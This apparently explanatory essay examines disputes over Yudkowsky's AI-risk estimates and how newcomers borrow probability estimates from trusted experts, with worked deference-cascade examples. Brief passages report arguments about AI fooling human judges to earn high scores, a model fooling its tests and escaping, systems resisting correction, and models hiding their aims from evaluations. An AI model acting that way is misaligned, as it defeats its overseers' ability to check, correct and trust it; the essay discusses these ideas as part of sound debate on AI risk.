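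Victoria Krakovna polled only eight people from one company and didn't ask them for a P(doom), so the poll can't show how many alignment researchers share Yudkowsky's estimate. It is better evidence that specialists can accept many of his technical warnings without accepting his conclusion. Krakovna later wrote that the team's views had probably stayed about the same or moved somewhat towards disagreement. She had hoped other groups would repeat the poll, but apparently none did.

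Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has made a simpler case against near-certainty. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he knew of no "particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He thought the suggestive arguments were enough to make this plausible and to justify significant effort to prevent it. Wiblin introduced him as an exception in AI safety, where most people think such goals are likely without a massive effort to avoid them.

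### Pope's objections to the evolution analogy

Yudkowsky repeated much of his case on the Bankless podcast in 2023. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, answered him in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He thought critics too often ignored the details of the pessimists' arguments, so he went through the interview claim by claim.

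Pope mainly criticized the comparison with evolution. He divided learning into levels. A person's genes set up a brain that can learn, much as a programmer's code sets up the training of a neural network. Experience then changes the connections in the brain, as training changes the numbers in the network. Natural selection works on the genes and has very little direct influence on what each person learns, whereas gradient descent directly changes the numbers that store what the AI has learned.

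Pope disputed Yudkowsky's use of ice cream to show how evolved desires go astray in a new environment. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution trained people to want honey and gazelle meat, and they then chose ice cream instead. Pope replied that these were two separate rounds of training. Ancient people ate gazelle, found it rewarding and learned to want it, and modern people do the same with ice cream. In his view, nobody's desires changed unexpectedly after training. He concluded that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, though he admitted that this isn't easy.

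Pope also doubted that AI minds would be as alien as Yudkowsky expected, because developers train them mostly on human writing. He thought Yudkowsky was wrong to treat alignment like computer security, where attackers search for the one flaw in a defence. He argued that a method that gave an AI good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution, because nobody is trying to steer the training towards the other 1%. He acknowledged that a badly misaligned AI would become an adversary, but thought the task was to avoid ever creating one.

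If Pope is right about evolution, Yudkowsky loses some of his best evidence that training tends to produce the wrong goals, but training could still produce them. Pope thought that training an AI to do something almost never makes it want to do that thing for its own sake. He compared this with water, which runs downhill without wanting to. This is close to Yudkowsky's point 16, and it leaves open what a powerful AI would want. The advice about rewards also assumes that people can recognise bad actions. Yudkowsky argued in points 18 and 20 that human judges make predictable mistakes, and that an AI could earn high scores by fooling them.

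Human development may be a better guide than evolution. Under Christiano's reply, one commenter argued that children reliably grow up to care about real things in the world, so a learning process can produce such values. Another answered that this doesn't show how a designer could choose what a mind will care about. The first replied that human values are fairly predictable, since parents don't wonder whether their child will grow up to care about door hinges. But evolution tuned the rewards that make children predictable through countless failures, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that developers can't risk failures once their systems are dangerous. Pope's objections are therefore a good reason to doubt a figure like 99%, but they don't by themselves support one as low as 5%.

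### What later AI systems showed

By 2026, people could compare some of the points with AI systems far more capable than those of 2022. In April that year, a LessWrong writer who goes by lc and is not an alignment researcher did so in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. The writer still agreed with most of the list but thought events had been kinder to Christiano's predictions than to Yudkowsky's. These are some of the points on which the evidence had a bearing:

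- **Abilities spread to unwanted tasks (point 8).** Yudkowsky had written that no one could build an AI able to drive red cars but not blue ones. lc replied that companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and that each skill improved much faster than the others. Critics in the comments answered that new models still tend to improve at many things together, and that models trained for software engineering also become better lawyers.
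- **Safe practice can't prepare an AI for world-changing work (point 11).** Christiano had expected early systems to train on small tasks and then combine those skills in large projects alongside people. lc thought this described the AI of 2026 very well.
- **Abilities will jump suddenly (point 15).** lc saw steady improvement and no such jump as of April 2026. A commenter objected that danger can arrive suddenly even when ability rises steadily. Several versions of a model might seem harmless, until the next is just capable enough to fool its tests and escape.
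- **Capable systems resist correction (point 23).** lc found that AI agents in ordinary use accepted changed instructions without a struggle. This counts against the idea that any system able to understand the reasons for resisting will do so. But an agent has little to gain by resisting a change to an everyday task, so it is weak evidence about one that could win a conflict with its developers.

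The evidence on whether AI can help with alignment was mixed. One commenter knew of stronger published results from automated safety research than from automated work on making AI more capable. Another replied that those results did not come from the kind of work needed to align a superintelligence, and that companies found it easiest to train the skills that speed up AI development. A third thought Anthropic's reports gave less and less assurance that its models were aligned, because many of its tests work only if a model cannot hide its aims.

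Christiano's record was not perfect either. A commenter who thought him somewhat ahead of Yudkowsky pointed out that he had lost a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano had also moved towards Yudkowsky on one of their central disagreements, the pace of progress. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He had earlier given a slow takeoff about a 70% chance, but according to the commenter, by 2026 he gave it only 40%.

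lc's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky relied on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" without saying how powerful that was. If no existing system is powerful enough, no existing system can prove him wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a similar complaint about his later book with Soares. This is a fair criticism of the confidence, but it doesn't refute the warning, since a disaster that happens only on the first critical try would leave no clear example beforehand. People can still test nearby claims. In September 2022, for instance, Yudkowsky bet against researchers finding, by the end of 2026, any useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been new to science in 2006. A commenter reported that his bet moved the market's estimate down to 25%.

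### What newcomers learned about the field

The last seven points would have left a student who knew nothing about AI safety research thinking the field was almost worthless. Yudkowsky wrote that nearly everyone in it chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and then publish a paper. He argued that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise, because the field couldn't recognise real progress. He said that every plan he had seen had an obvious hole, and that humanity was leaving the job of finding the holes to "one tired guy with health problems".

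Yudkowsky was also discouraging about new recruits. In most fields, young scientists start out hopeful, fail, and become the experienced cynics who warn the next generation. He thought nobody would live long enough to do this with AI, so newcomers had to adopt the cynics' view in advance. In his view, a core researcher had to be able to write his list from scratch, unprompted, so reading it was not enough. He conceded that very talented people in their twenties who had done the reading had a better chance of contributing than a random person.

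These points could affect a reader's P(doom) in two ways. If almost nobody is doing useful work, a solution is less likely to arrive in time, and that is a legitimate reason for a higher estimate. But the same claim also gives the reader a reason to ignore researchers with lower estimates, since they supposedly can't see the real difficulties. A newcomer who accepts this on Yudkowsky's word has deferred to him about whom to believe as well as about AI. Finding the technical points convincing is not enough to justify that deference, because most of them are about machines rather than the quality of other people's research.

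Christiano shared some of Yudkowsky's low opinion of the field, but thought Yudkowsky's test for a good researcher was wrong. He saw the list mainly as persuasion or teaching that collected existing points, and didn't think other researchers should have prioritised writing one. As a counterexample, he offered a report from his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. He counted at least ten difficulties in the report that were as serious as the 20 or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and about half of those he counted were missing from the list. He also saw no particular reason to defer to Yudkowsky about what a plan for survival should look like.

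Most of the DeepMind respondents didn't think researchers had to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress. One pointed out that no existing field works that way. Another said they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had, but saw little use in such a document except to shock people into action.

Newcomers were more likely to see the list than these answers to it. According to lc, many young LessWrong readers outside the San Francisco Bay Area had come to the site for Yudkowsky's older essays on reasoning, and first saw all the arguments for doom in one place in 2022. Christiano's reply appeared within weeks and the DeepMind poll by August, but some disagreement went unpublished, including a list of objections by Alex Turner. One DeepMind respondent said that anyone with a lower P(doom) basically had to disagree with Yudkowsky's claim that too few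 people understood the danger, though "there's not really an argument to respond to".

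## How newcomers borrow estimates from people they trust

Few newcomers can judge whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right about how neural networks learn. But they can see that Yudkowsky has worked on AI for more than twenty years and expects disaster. His opinion gives them some evidence, as a radiologist's opinion does for a patient who can't read an X-ray.

How much a newcomer learns from an expert's opinion depends on how many times likelier the expert would be to hold it if doom were coming than if it weren't. She should multiply her odds of doom by that number. If she thinks Yudkowsky would be five times likelier to be this pessimistic in a doomed world, she multiplies by 5, but her estimate doesn't change if she thinks he would have ended up a pessimist either way.

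A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, said they had read Yudkowsky's early essays in 2014 and 2015. They found the case for dangerous AI sensible, but mostly deferred to him after noticing "how much smarter he was than me on these things". "Timelines" are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

### How one opinion becomes four

Suppose a student concludes from her own reading that there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears that a founder expects this to happen, and she multiplies her odds by 5, which raises her estimate to 36%. Over the next month, three friends tell her that they expect it too. All three got this view from the same founder, but none of them mentions it, so she treats their opinions as independent and multiplies her odds by 5 again for each friend.

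| What the student hears | Her odds of doom | Her P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The founder's opinion | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| The first friend repeats it | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| The second friend repeats it | 125 to 9 | 93% |
| The third friend repeats it | 625 to 9 | 99% |

The student learned nothing about AI after the founder spoke, so her estimate should still be 36%. She did the arithmetic carefully, but she didn't know where her friends had got their opinions.

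In practice, friends usually add a little evidence of their own. If each had checked enough of the argument to justify multiplying her odds by 1.5, she should end up at about 65%. Cascades can also start from a sceptic. If she hears one sceptic's view from four people and divides her odds by 5 each time, her estimate falls from 10% to about 0.02%.

Clarke suspected something like this was happening with timelines. He thought only a small fraction of the people who quoted a date had worked on the question themselves, and that everyone might be adjusting their estimates in response to everyone else's when all the knowledge came from the same ten or so people. This would make them too sure of their dates, and they might come to believe that the community had more or less settled the question. Groups of friends could also converge on a date for no good reason. He thought discussions of P(doom)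 might have the same problem.

In 2018, more than a dozen people told one commenter that AI would very soon reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter found a couple of those smart people, who had got the view from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached that level about a year later, so Hassabis and the people who trusted him were right. But anyone who had treated these as a dozen independent forecasts would have been far too confident beforehand.

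### Whom forum users said they trusted

Clarke also tried to find out who the ten people were. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reported a survey of 91 EA Forum and LessWrong users in October 2022, six months after Yudkowsky's "dignity" essay. Respondents could name the three sources they deferred to most on timelines, including themselves if they relied on their independent impression.

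The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had debated Yudkowsky in 2021 and had written a long report that forecast AI progress from comparisons with the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo (a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon) and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Clarke and McCaffary then gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but left the same groups.

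Yudkowsky was therefore influential but did not dominate. Cotra alone drew more answers than Yudkowsky and MIRI combined: she drew at least twice as many as Yudkowsky, and MIRI drew at most about half as many as he did. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra with Karnofsky, Christiano and her own report because their views rested on similar assumptions. A forum user who consulted all three people could easily have taken their views for three separate checks on the same date.

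The survey is weaker evidence about P(doom), because someone could take a date from Cotra and still take the chance of disaster from Yudkowsky, who was better known for predicting the outcome than the year. Anyone could answer, so the 91 volunteers may not resemble other forum users, let alone newcomers. The survey also did not measure how much each source had changed their views.

The survey probably also undercounted deference. One commenter had expected fewer people to name themselves, and suspected that some did so because it's "cool" to have a view of one's own. Another thought this could happen even in an anonymous survey, because people don't like to admit to themselves that they have no view. Some of the less popular sources may also have been deferring to the popular ones. Cotra later wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety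 group, and to engineers with similar experience. Counting her and Greenblatt as independent forecasters therefore partly counts Greenblatt twice.

### When an argument works as testimony

Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much they needed to check a borrowed opinion before it counted as their own. Clarke thought that someone who hears an argument, examines it and finds it convincing has formed an independent impression, even if Yudkowsky wrote the argument. In his view, people defer only when they change their minds because of who believes the argument.

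A commenter doubted that people can tell when they are borrowing an estimate. If a respected researcher says that AI is a few years away for certain technical reasons, the listener may believe that the reasons persuaded her when she really used them as an excuse to trust the researcher. She has also heard a filtered set of arguments, so the commenter suggested asking whether the researcher would have mentioned the counterarguments and how she came to be talking to that researcher. She could also ask whether she would have changed her estimate as much if a stranger had given her the same reasons.

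The forecaster Nuño Sempere felt this pressure over Soares's "multi-stage fallacy", the claim that splitting a disaster into many steps makes it look too unlikely. Sempere wanted to give the argument some weight and keep making such calculations, but people around him seemed to expect him to accept that Soares had discredited the method. One of Soares's defenders thought Soares and Yudkowsky had shown that such calculations aren't reliable in general. But the defender thought "debunked" was too strong a word for Soares's case against a separate idea, that an AI catastrophe happens only if many things all go wrong. A newcomer who hears only that Soares has debunked that idea learns his conclusion without his argument.

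People can also react against someone they distrust. A commenter under Clarke's post called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current AI methods can lead to AGI. If nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, a reader who hears his doubts may conclude that AGI is coming even sooner, relying on her group's opinion of him instead of assessing what he said.

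### Deferring at a discount

The student in the example gave the founder's opinion a fixed weight, but listeners usually move further when they hear a bigger number. Another commenter under Clarke's post proposed testing how people update against a rule from a paper on the subject, in which you multiply your own odds by the other person's. Under this rule, the example's factor of 5 corresponds to a founder who says 83%, or odds of 5 to 1. A founder who says 99% would move the same student from 10% to 92% in one step.

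The rule suits two people who started at even odds and then gathered separate evidence. In other cases it can give strange results. For example, if a friend said 30%, the student would have to drop from 10% to below 5%, because under the rule, any estimate below 50% counts as evidence against doom.

Many people change their own estimates much less than this when they hear a very high one. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) was uneasy about figures such as 80% by 2070 because he worried about which arguments people look for and pass on, bad reasoning habits in the community, and long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts. He still thought the risk was important.

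A commenter who worked at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, speaking personally, replied that they already allowed for such problems by "deferring at a discount". They found the arguments of well-informed pessimists fairly persuasive and arrived at a middling probability, then lowered it to about 5% for the kinds of reasons Sempere gave.

One drawback, according to the commenter, is that if listeners mark down every estimate, a speaker who wants them to end up with the right figure has a reason to exaggerate. If everyone halves what they hear, for example, a researcher who believes 40% has to say 80% to convince them of 40%. Once her listeners realise this, they may discount more steeply, and a colleague who does believe 80% then cannot convince them of it. The discount is also unfair to a researcher who has already lowered her own figure to allow for overconfidence, since her listeners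 will lower it again.

Another participant accepted that the incentive could exist but didn't see people acting on it. There is little sign that Yudkowsky did. He wrote in April 2022 that people should not distort the truth for effect, and his bluntest essay gave no percentage that he could have exaggerated. The same participant also objected that so many people who applied the discount ended up at 5%. They suspected that 5% often just meant "can't rule it out", and asked why the commenter had stopped at one in 20 rather than one in 1,000. Nobody has a principled way to set the size of the discount, so two people who defer to the same pessimist can easily reach very different estimates.

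### A newcomer asks for reasons

In 2022 a LessWrong user called Yitz posted *Convince me that humanity is as doomed by AGI as Yudkowsky*, asking for the best case that alignment was hopeless so that he wouldn't have to rely on trust. He had been heavily involved in the online community for a few months and was "quite freaked out" by its despair. He thought it wise to worry when smarter people were scared, even without fully understanding the danger, but he didn't want to get swept up in the crowd. Yudkowsky had reported trying and failing to solve the problem, but without more detail this didn't impress Yitz.

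Yitz listed the assumptions he thought the pessimists were making. They assumed that AGI is possible and will probably arrive within a century, that by default it will have goals that are terrible for people, and that people won't be able to stop it. They also assumed that nobody has a promising solution, and that one found after the first dangerous system arrives would be too late. Yitz added that most AI researchers remained unconvinced, which he took as a sign that the arguments were weaker than they seemed. He was therefore relying on other people's opinions on both sides, weighing Yudkowsky's fear against the researchers' calm.

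The fullest answer to Yitz went through his list point by point. The writer noted that human brains show general intelligence is physically possible. To explain the danger, the writer used orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky later took for granted in his own list, and gave examples, such as a machine told to make someone happy that might wire their brain's pleasure centres to a wall socket. Yitz could check these arguments without knowing anything about the writer.

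Yitz couldn't do that with the answer to his point about AI researchers. The writer said that most people follow habits and reject any argument that would disturb a comfortable routine. This may be true of some researchers, but it is a claim about their motives, and he would mostly have had to take it on trust. It also removed his main evidence on the other side.

Yitz came away convinced that AGI was possible and likely within a century, that people couldn't stop a hostile one, and that whoever built it first would have a decisive advantage. He wasn't sure that an AGI's goals would be bad. He wondered whether minds might converge on similar values, as several kinds of crustacean have separately evolved into crabs. The writer replied that minds may converge on useful methods without sharing the same ultimate goals. Yitz still didn't understand the "sheer hopelessness". The writer didn't fully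 share it either, because they saw "quite a lot of hope" in experiments on AI systems too weak to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky also replied, offering "a minor token of how much you're missing". Yitz had written that AGI would be dangerous if its builders were not "sufficiently educated" about alignment. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could educate them, because no solution existed to teach. He said that cautious builders would fail too, and that if they held back, the next group would destroy the world. Yitz agreed that there were no teachers yet, but thought researchers might find a solution with luck and time. He told Yudkowsky he would accept the rest of the case if he were convinced that all current and near-future alignment research was bound to fail. Yudkowsky had asserted something close to that in his reply, but had not argued for it.

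One reader called Yudkowsky's reply rude. Yitz thought it assumed he was inferior and that this tone would put many people off, but he also said Yudkowsky's essays had changed his life. A newcomer with that history may find it hard to treat the reply as one opinion among many.

Other participants argued about how many experts were pessimists. One wrote that near-certainty came largely from Yudkowsky and some of his MIRI colleagues, that a lot of deference was involved, and that most alignment researchers disagreed. Another had just been to a lunch for 10 to 15 people who put the probability of doom above 75%, including people from DeepMind and two university institutes, though many of them had worked or dealt with MIRI. A third guessed that about 35% of full-time alignment researchers would put it above 80%. A fourth offered to bet at 2 to 1 that the share was lower. The best figures in the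 thread came from a survey in early 2021, before the founders' bluntest statements. Of 27 people who had done a lot of technical safety research, three answered above 80% on at least one version of the question, and at least two of the three worked at MIRI.

Yitz also asked for the opposite case in *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI*. One commenter called predictions of 99% or more "jumping the gun", because nobody knew how the AI would work, when it would arrive or what researchers would do to control it. Yitz had first become alarmed because people he respected were alarmed, but by asking for reasons on both sides, he could investigate their concern without adopting their estimate.

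### Saying where a number came from

As a remedy, Clarke proposed that people say whom they are deferring to and ask others how they arrived at their views. In one of his model answers, someone says she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's framework and got 2030, but doesn't know whether she accepts its assumptions. In others, she says that she simply trusts Cotra, who seems to have thought about it most, or that she has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. If the student's three friends had said "I got this from the founder", the student would have stayed at 36%.

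This works only if people answer. The commenter with the story from 2018 had spent the past year asking people where their timelines came from. Some ignored the question, and others said only that they had heard a lot of people say the same thing.

People can also keep their independent impressions separate from their all-things-considered views. Another commenter wrote that someone who instead replaces her own estimate with an expert's may end up closer to the truth, but her number no longer rests on her own model of the problem. When a surprising new AI system comes out, she can't tell whether to raise or lower her estimate and has to ask the expert again.

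Greenblatt tries to keep the two kinds of view apart in public, and usually states something close to his view before deferring to other experts. In the *Broad Timelines* discussion, he gave a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He wrote that counting other experts would spread his forecast out and make his median somewhat later, but wouldn't change much. A newcomer's two figures may be much further apart. The student's would be 10% before deferring and 36% after, and a friend who already knew the founder's opinion should count only the 10%.

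## How far a newcomer should defer to the founders

A newcomer who knows where each opinion came from still has to decide how much weight to give the founders' opinions. Ben Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time thinking about AI risk. He said so in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, posted on the EA Forum on 19 June 2022, the same day as Christiano's reply to the list of lethalities.

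Garfinkel took the risk seriously. He supported the growth of AI safety research in an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and careers they attracted. He is now executive director of GovAI, which advises decision-makers on advanced AI. In 2022 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent. He called this view volatile and said that even a risk of that size was extremely high.

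### What Garfinkel feared from high estimates

Garfinkel wrote most of the post after Yudkowsky's "dignity" essay, when he thought a decent number of people were more frightened than they needed to be. If they overestimated the risk, they might neglect other dangers, including other ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. He also expected anxiety and alienation. Outsiders might find the community irrational, cultish or even threatening, which would make it harder to recruit and keep people. He later added that, more rarely, someone who expected doom might do something drastic and harmful.

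Anxiety and a bad reputation are good reasons to check a high estimate carefully, but they aren't evidence that it is wrong, because a correct estimate of 99% could also cause them. Garfinkel didn't want anyone to understate their concern to avoid these harms, because he thought dishonesty would be corrosive.

He was especially concerned about new members, who may not know how widely opinions in the field vary. He had even come across the idea that Yudkowsky was almost the only person who could think clearly about alignment risk.

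Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky tends to be too confident. He pointed to Yudkowsky's failed forecasts about nanotechnology and AGI, and to his 2008 expectation that a small team with little computing power would suddenly build a world-changing AI. He also thought Yudkowsky had overrated some of his own arguments for AI risk. Garfinkel called these examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better.

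Garfinkel suggested that a newcomer could give a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who have thought about the subject. He considered this better than singling out Yudkowsky but still far from ideal, since some people deserve more weight and selection effects may make the group too pessimistic. If, for example, one of ten such people put the chance of doom at 99% and the other nine put it at 15%, the average would be about 23%. Counting the pessimist three times because he is a founder would raise it to 36%.

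The weight people give their own reasoning matters just as much. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* puts the probability of doom at 42% based on the arguments alone and 17% after allowing for other considerations. The 17% was higher than the writer's previous overall estimate, mostly because the writer now discounted their own reasoning less.

### Ngo's case for following ideas

Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he downvoted the post. He thought it judged an original thinker by the standards of a forecaster. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Other researchers often have no embarrassing forecasts because they never made big claims. Ngo would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, mainly when deciding which ideas to take seriously.

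He also pointed out that the EA community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he considered better evidence about Yudkowsky than anything in Garfinkel's post. This evidence is hard to weigh, because a deference cascade could have caused the same movement.

Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky could be unusually innovative without his probability estimates deserving unusual weight. The community had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%.

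Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He proposed correcting for this and then giving significant weight to Yudkowsky's whole worldview. He objected to borrowing a person's answers one question at a time, because those answers depend on each other. For example, a donor might accept Yudkowsky's view of how dangerous AI is and move all her money into AI safety. But Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky also expected such money to achieve very little, so she would be acting on one of his views and ignoring the other.

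Ngo also worried about rewarding people for sounding well calibrated. Some researchers state their independent impressions, while others state their all-things-considered views, which take other people's opinions into account and so tend to sound more moderate. If everyone defers to the moderate ones, they create a deference cascade. Ngo thought it was hard to tell whether Yudkowsky's independent judgement was worse calibrated than other people's or whether Yudkowsky was just more willing to state it.

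### Shah's reply that the numbers change decisions

Rohin Shah thought Ngo's approach suited researchers looking for new ideas, but that people making decisions now also needed the probabilities, for example to decide whether funders should move nearly all their money for preventing pandemics into AI. Shah had calculated in a comment that a 99.99% chance of doom would make work to prevent extinction from pandemics 10,000 times less valuable, since it matters only if people survive AI. His own estimate was below 50%, which reduces the value by less than a factor of 2.

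Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was around 95% and that the higher figure left out "miracles". Even at 95%, the value of the pandemic work falls by a factor of 20.

Another example was what organisers should give newcomers to read. Shah would give a representative set of alignment papers a more than 50% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would give them less than 1%. By those estimates, the papers are more than 50 times as valuable on Shah's view as on Yudkowsky's.

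He also asked whether someone should set up an organisation to improve Yudkowsky's health. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would expect to reduce the risk by perhaps 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, and would expect the rest of the field to reduce it by no more than 0.01 percentage points. By those estimates, the health project would be about 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work. Shah himself considered it 10 to 100 times less important than that work.

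### Ngo's counter-calculation

Ngo thought these guesses were uncharitable to Yudkowsky. He also thought Shah had left out an important connection, which is that helping Yudkowsky is valuable mainly if a few key claims behind his research are true. Ngo supposed that Yudkowsky gave those claims a 90% chance and that he himself gave them 10%. With those numbers, even someone who switched from deferring entirely to Ngo to deferring entirely to Yudkowsky would value the organisation only nine times as highly.

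He thought the realistic choice was narrower still. For simplicity, he assumed that every other AI safety researcher shared his own view. A person who gives Yudkowsky no special weight then puts the chance at about 0.1. Someone who follows Ngo's advice first halves Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, then gives the result 30% of the weight and everyone else 70%:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

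This is about twice 0.1, so the organisation looks about twice as valuable. Ngo considered that a small difference.

Shah called Ngo's method a "crazy way" to compare projects. He imagined choosing between a programme to treat children for worms and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people cash. If one person is 70% sure that the supporters of deworming are right and another is 50% sure, the first would value deworming only 1.4 times as much as the second under Ngo's method. The method ignores how much good each programme does if its supporters are right.

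Shah and Ngo got different results partly because they used opposite ends of the probability scale. In Shah's pandemic example, the value depends on the chance of survival, which can shrink towards zero. Ngo's depends on the chance that Yudkowsky is right, which can't rise above 1, so someone who starts at 0.1 can raise it at most tenfold.

Shah and Ngo also assumed different amounts of deference. Shah's factor of 10,000 applies to someone who adopts the 99.99% estimate outright, while Ngo's factor of 2 applies to someone who mixes a corrected estimate with other people's. The table below applies Ngo's way of mixing to Shah's pandemic example. It uses a made-up figure of 10% for every other researcher's estimate of the chance of doom.

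| Weight on Yudkowsky's supposed 99.99% | Resulting P(doom) | Value left in preventing extinction from pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| 30%, after halving his estimate | 22% | 78% |
| 30%, with no correction | 37% | 63% |
| 90%, with no correction | 91% | 9% |
| 100%, with no correction | 99.99% | 0.01% |

A funder who gives Yudkowsky 30% of the weight therefore has little reason to abandon work on pandemics, even if she doesn't correct his estimate. But this conclusion depends on her averaging their probabilities. If she starts at 10% and multiplies her odds by his instead, her probability of doom rises to 99.9% and the value of the pandemic work falls by a factor of about 1,100.

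Averaging gives much less protection when someone expects one project to do enormous good. Suppose the other researchers think that all existing alignment work will reduce the risk by 5 percentage points and that the health project would reduce it by 0.1, which makes the existing work look 50 times as valuable. If the funder gives 30% of the weight to Shah's guesses about Yudkowsky's view, the two come out almost equal, at about 3.5 and 3.1 points. Shah was right that partial deference can greatly change a decision. But the result depends on his guess that Yudkowsky would expect the health project to reduce the risk by 10 points, and Ngo didn't think Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

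### Sharing decisions between worldviews

Ngo developed his side of the argument the following month in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He proposed finding a compromise between different worldviews' recommendations without first merging the beliefs behind them. He compared this to a parliament in which more trusted worldviews get more votes, and each can trade influence over minor matters for influence over those most important to it. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, he had suggested that Yudkowsky's worldview might get some time in the training of promising new researchers without taking all the money from pandemic prevention.

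In this system, correcting someone's overconfidence often changes little. Someone who gives a technology a 90% chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend preparing for it, and so will someone who gives it 50%. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee good advice. Ngo imagined a futurist who correctly foresees that computing power will drive AI progress but believes that nobody can affect the future, so his forecasts would be useful but he would have no idea what anyone should do.

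Shah thought that this was a reasonable way to defer, but that the size of each share still mattered. If a funder lowers one worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3, a fifth of her resources goes elsewhere. Ngo accepted that deference mattered to people making decisions, but still thought they should care less about exact probabilities. At that point he gave Yudkowsky's worldview about 15% or 20%, up from the 10% in his calculation.

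Ngo and Shah also disagreed about how to choose whom to trust. Shah thought the quality of someone's past advice would be the best guide if people could judge it, but that is very hard. Stated beliefs are a weaker guide but much easier to check. Ngo gave more weight to whether someone had a coherent worldview, while Shah thought most experts were coherent enough that this hardly distinguished them. Shah also thought that judging coherence took expertise in the field, which would make it especially hard for a newcomer.

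A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ngo's post thought his approach was "totally the wrong direction". The commenter argued that, in practice, a worldview yields strong predictions about a few things and implies little about the rest, as the 2021 MIRI debates often showed. People can therefore combine worldviews by using each where its predictions are strong. A newcomer could learn from Yudkowsky why training may produce the wrong goals and use other sources on subjects where his view predicts little. But this won't settle the cases where Yudkowsky and Christiano make strong claims that contradict each other.

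### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel later admitted that his post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* hadn't properly defended its central claim. The post concluded that Yudkowsky's poor forecasts at least cancelled out his long experience and early insights, but it didn't explain how to weigh them. Garfinkel said he would now either argue for that conclusion or present the post as "some evidence" about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are.

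He also regretted not explaining that his examples were the ones that came to mind after he had read old papers and mailing lists. He would qualify or remove the one about "coherence arguments", which try to predict how advanced AI will behave from the mathematics of consistent choice, because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's use of them. He would also make clear that he was criticising Yudkowsky's early confidence in a sudden leap in AI ability, and was not claiming that researchers now agreed no such leap would happen.

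Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky had a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. A critic had compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast to a foolish high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people that age decide a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then start an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He also found the forecast strikingly similar to what Yudkowsky was predicting about AI. That similarity is a fair reason to keep the example, though a forecast from 1999 is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's judgement than a recent one.

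Garfinkel also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, or may have accepted it early because they were too confident. Someone who starts out doubtful and changes their mind, as Holden Karnofsky did about AI risk, has at least shown some openness to evidence. Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, all else being equal.

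As evidence that deference was already affecting people, he cited the strong reaction to the "dignity" essay, which contained no substantial new arguments. He couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. The reaction is good evidence that readers cared what Yudkowsky believed, but it doesn't show how much they changed their estimates.

### Deference that Yudkowsky didn't ask for

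Garfinkel said that Yudkowsky wasn't asking anyone to defer to him. Yudkowsky had explained his views at length so that people could judge them, and had often warned against too much deference. In his list of lethalities, he wrote that he wanted researchers who could have written it themselves, an ability nobody gains by trusting him.

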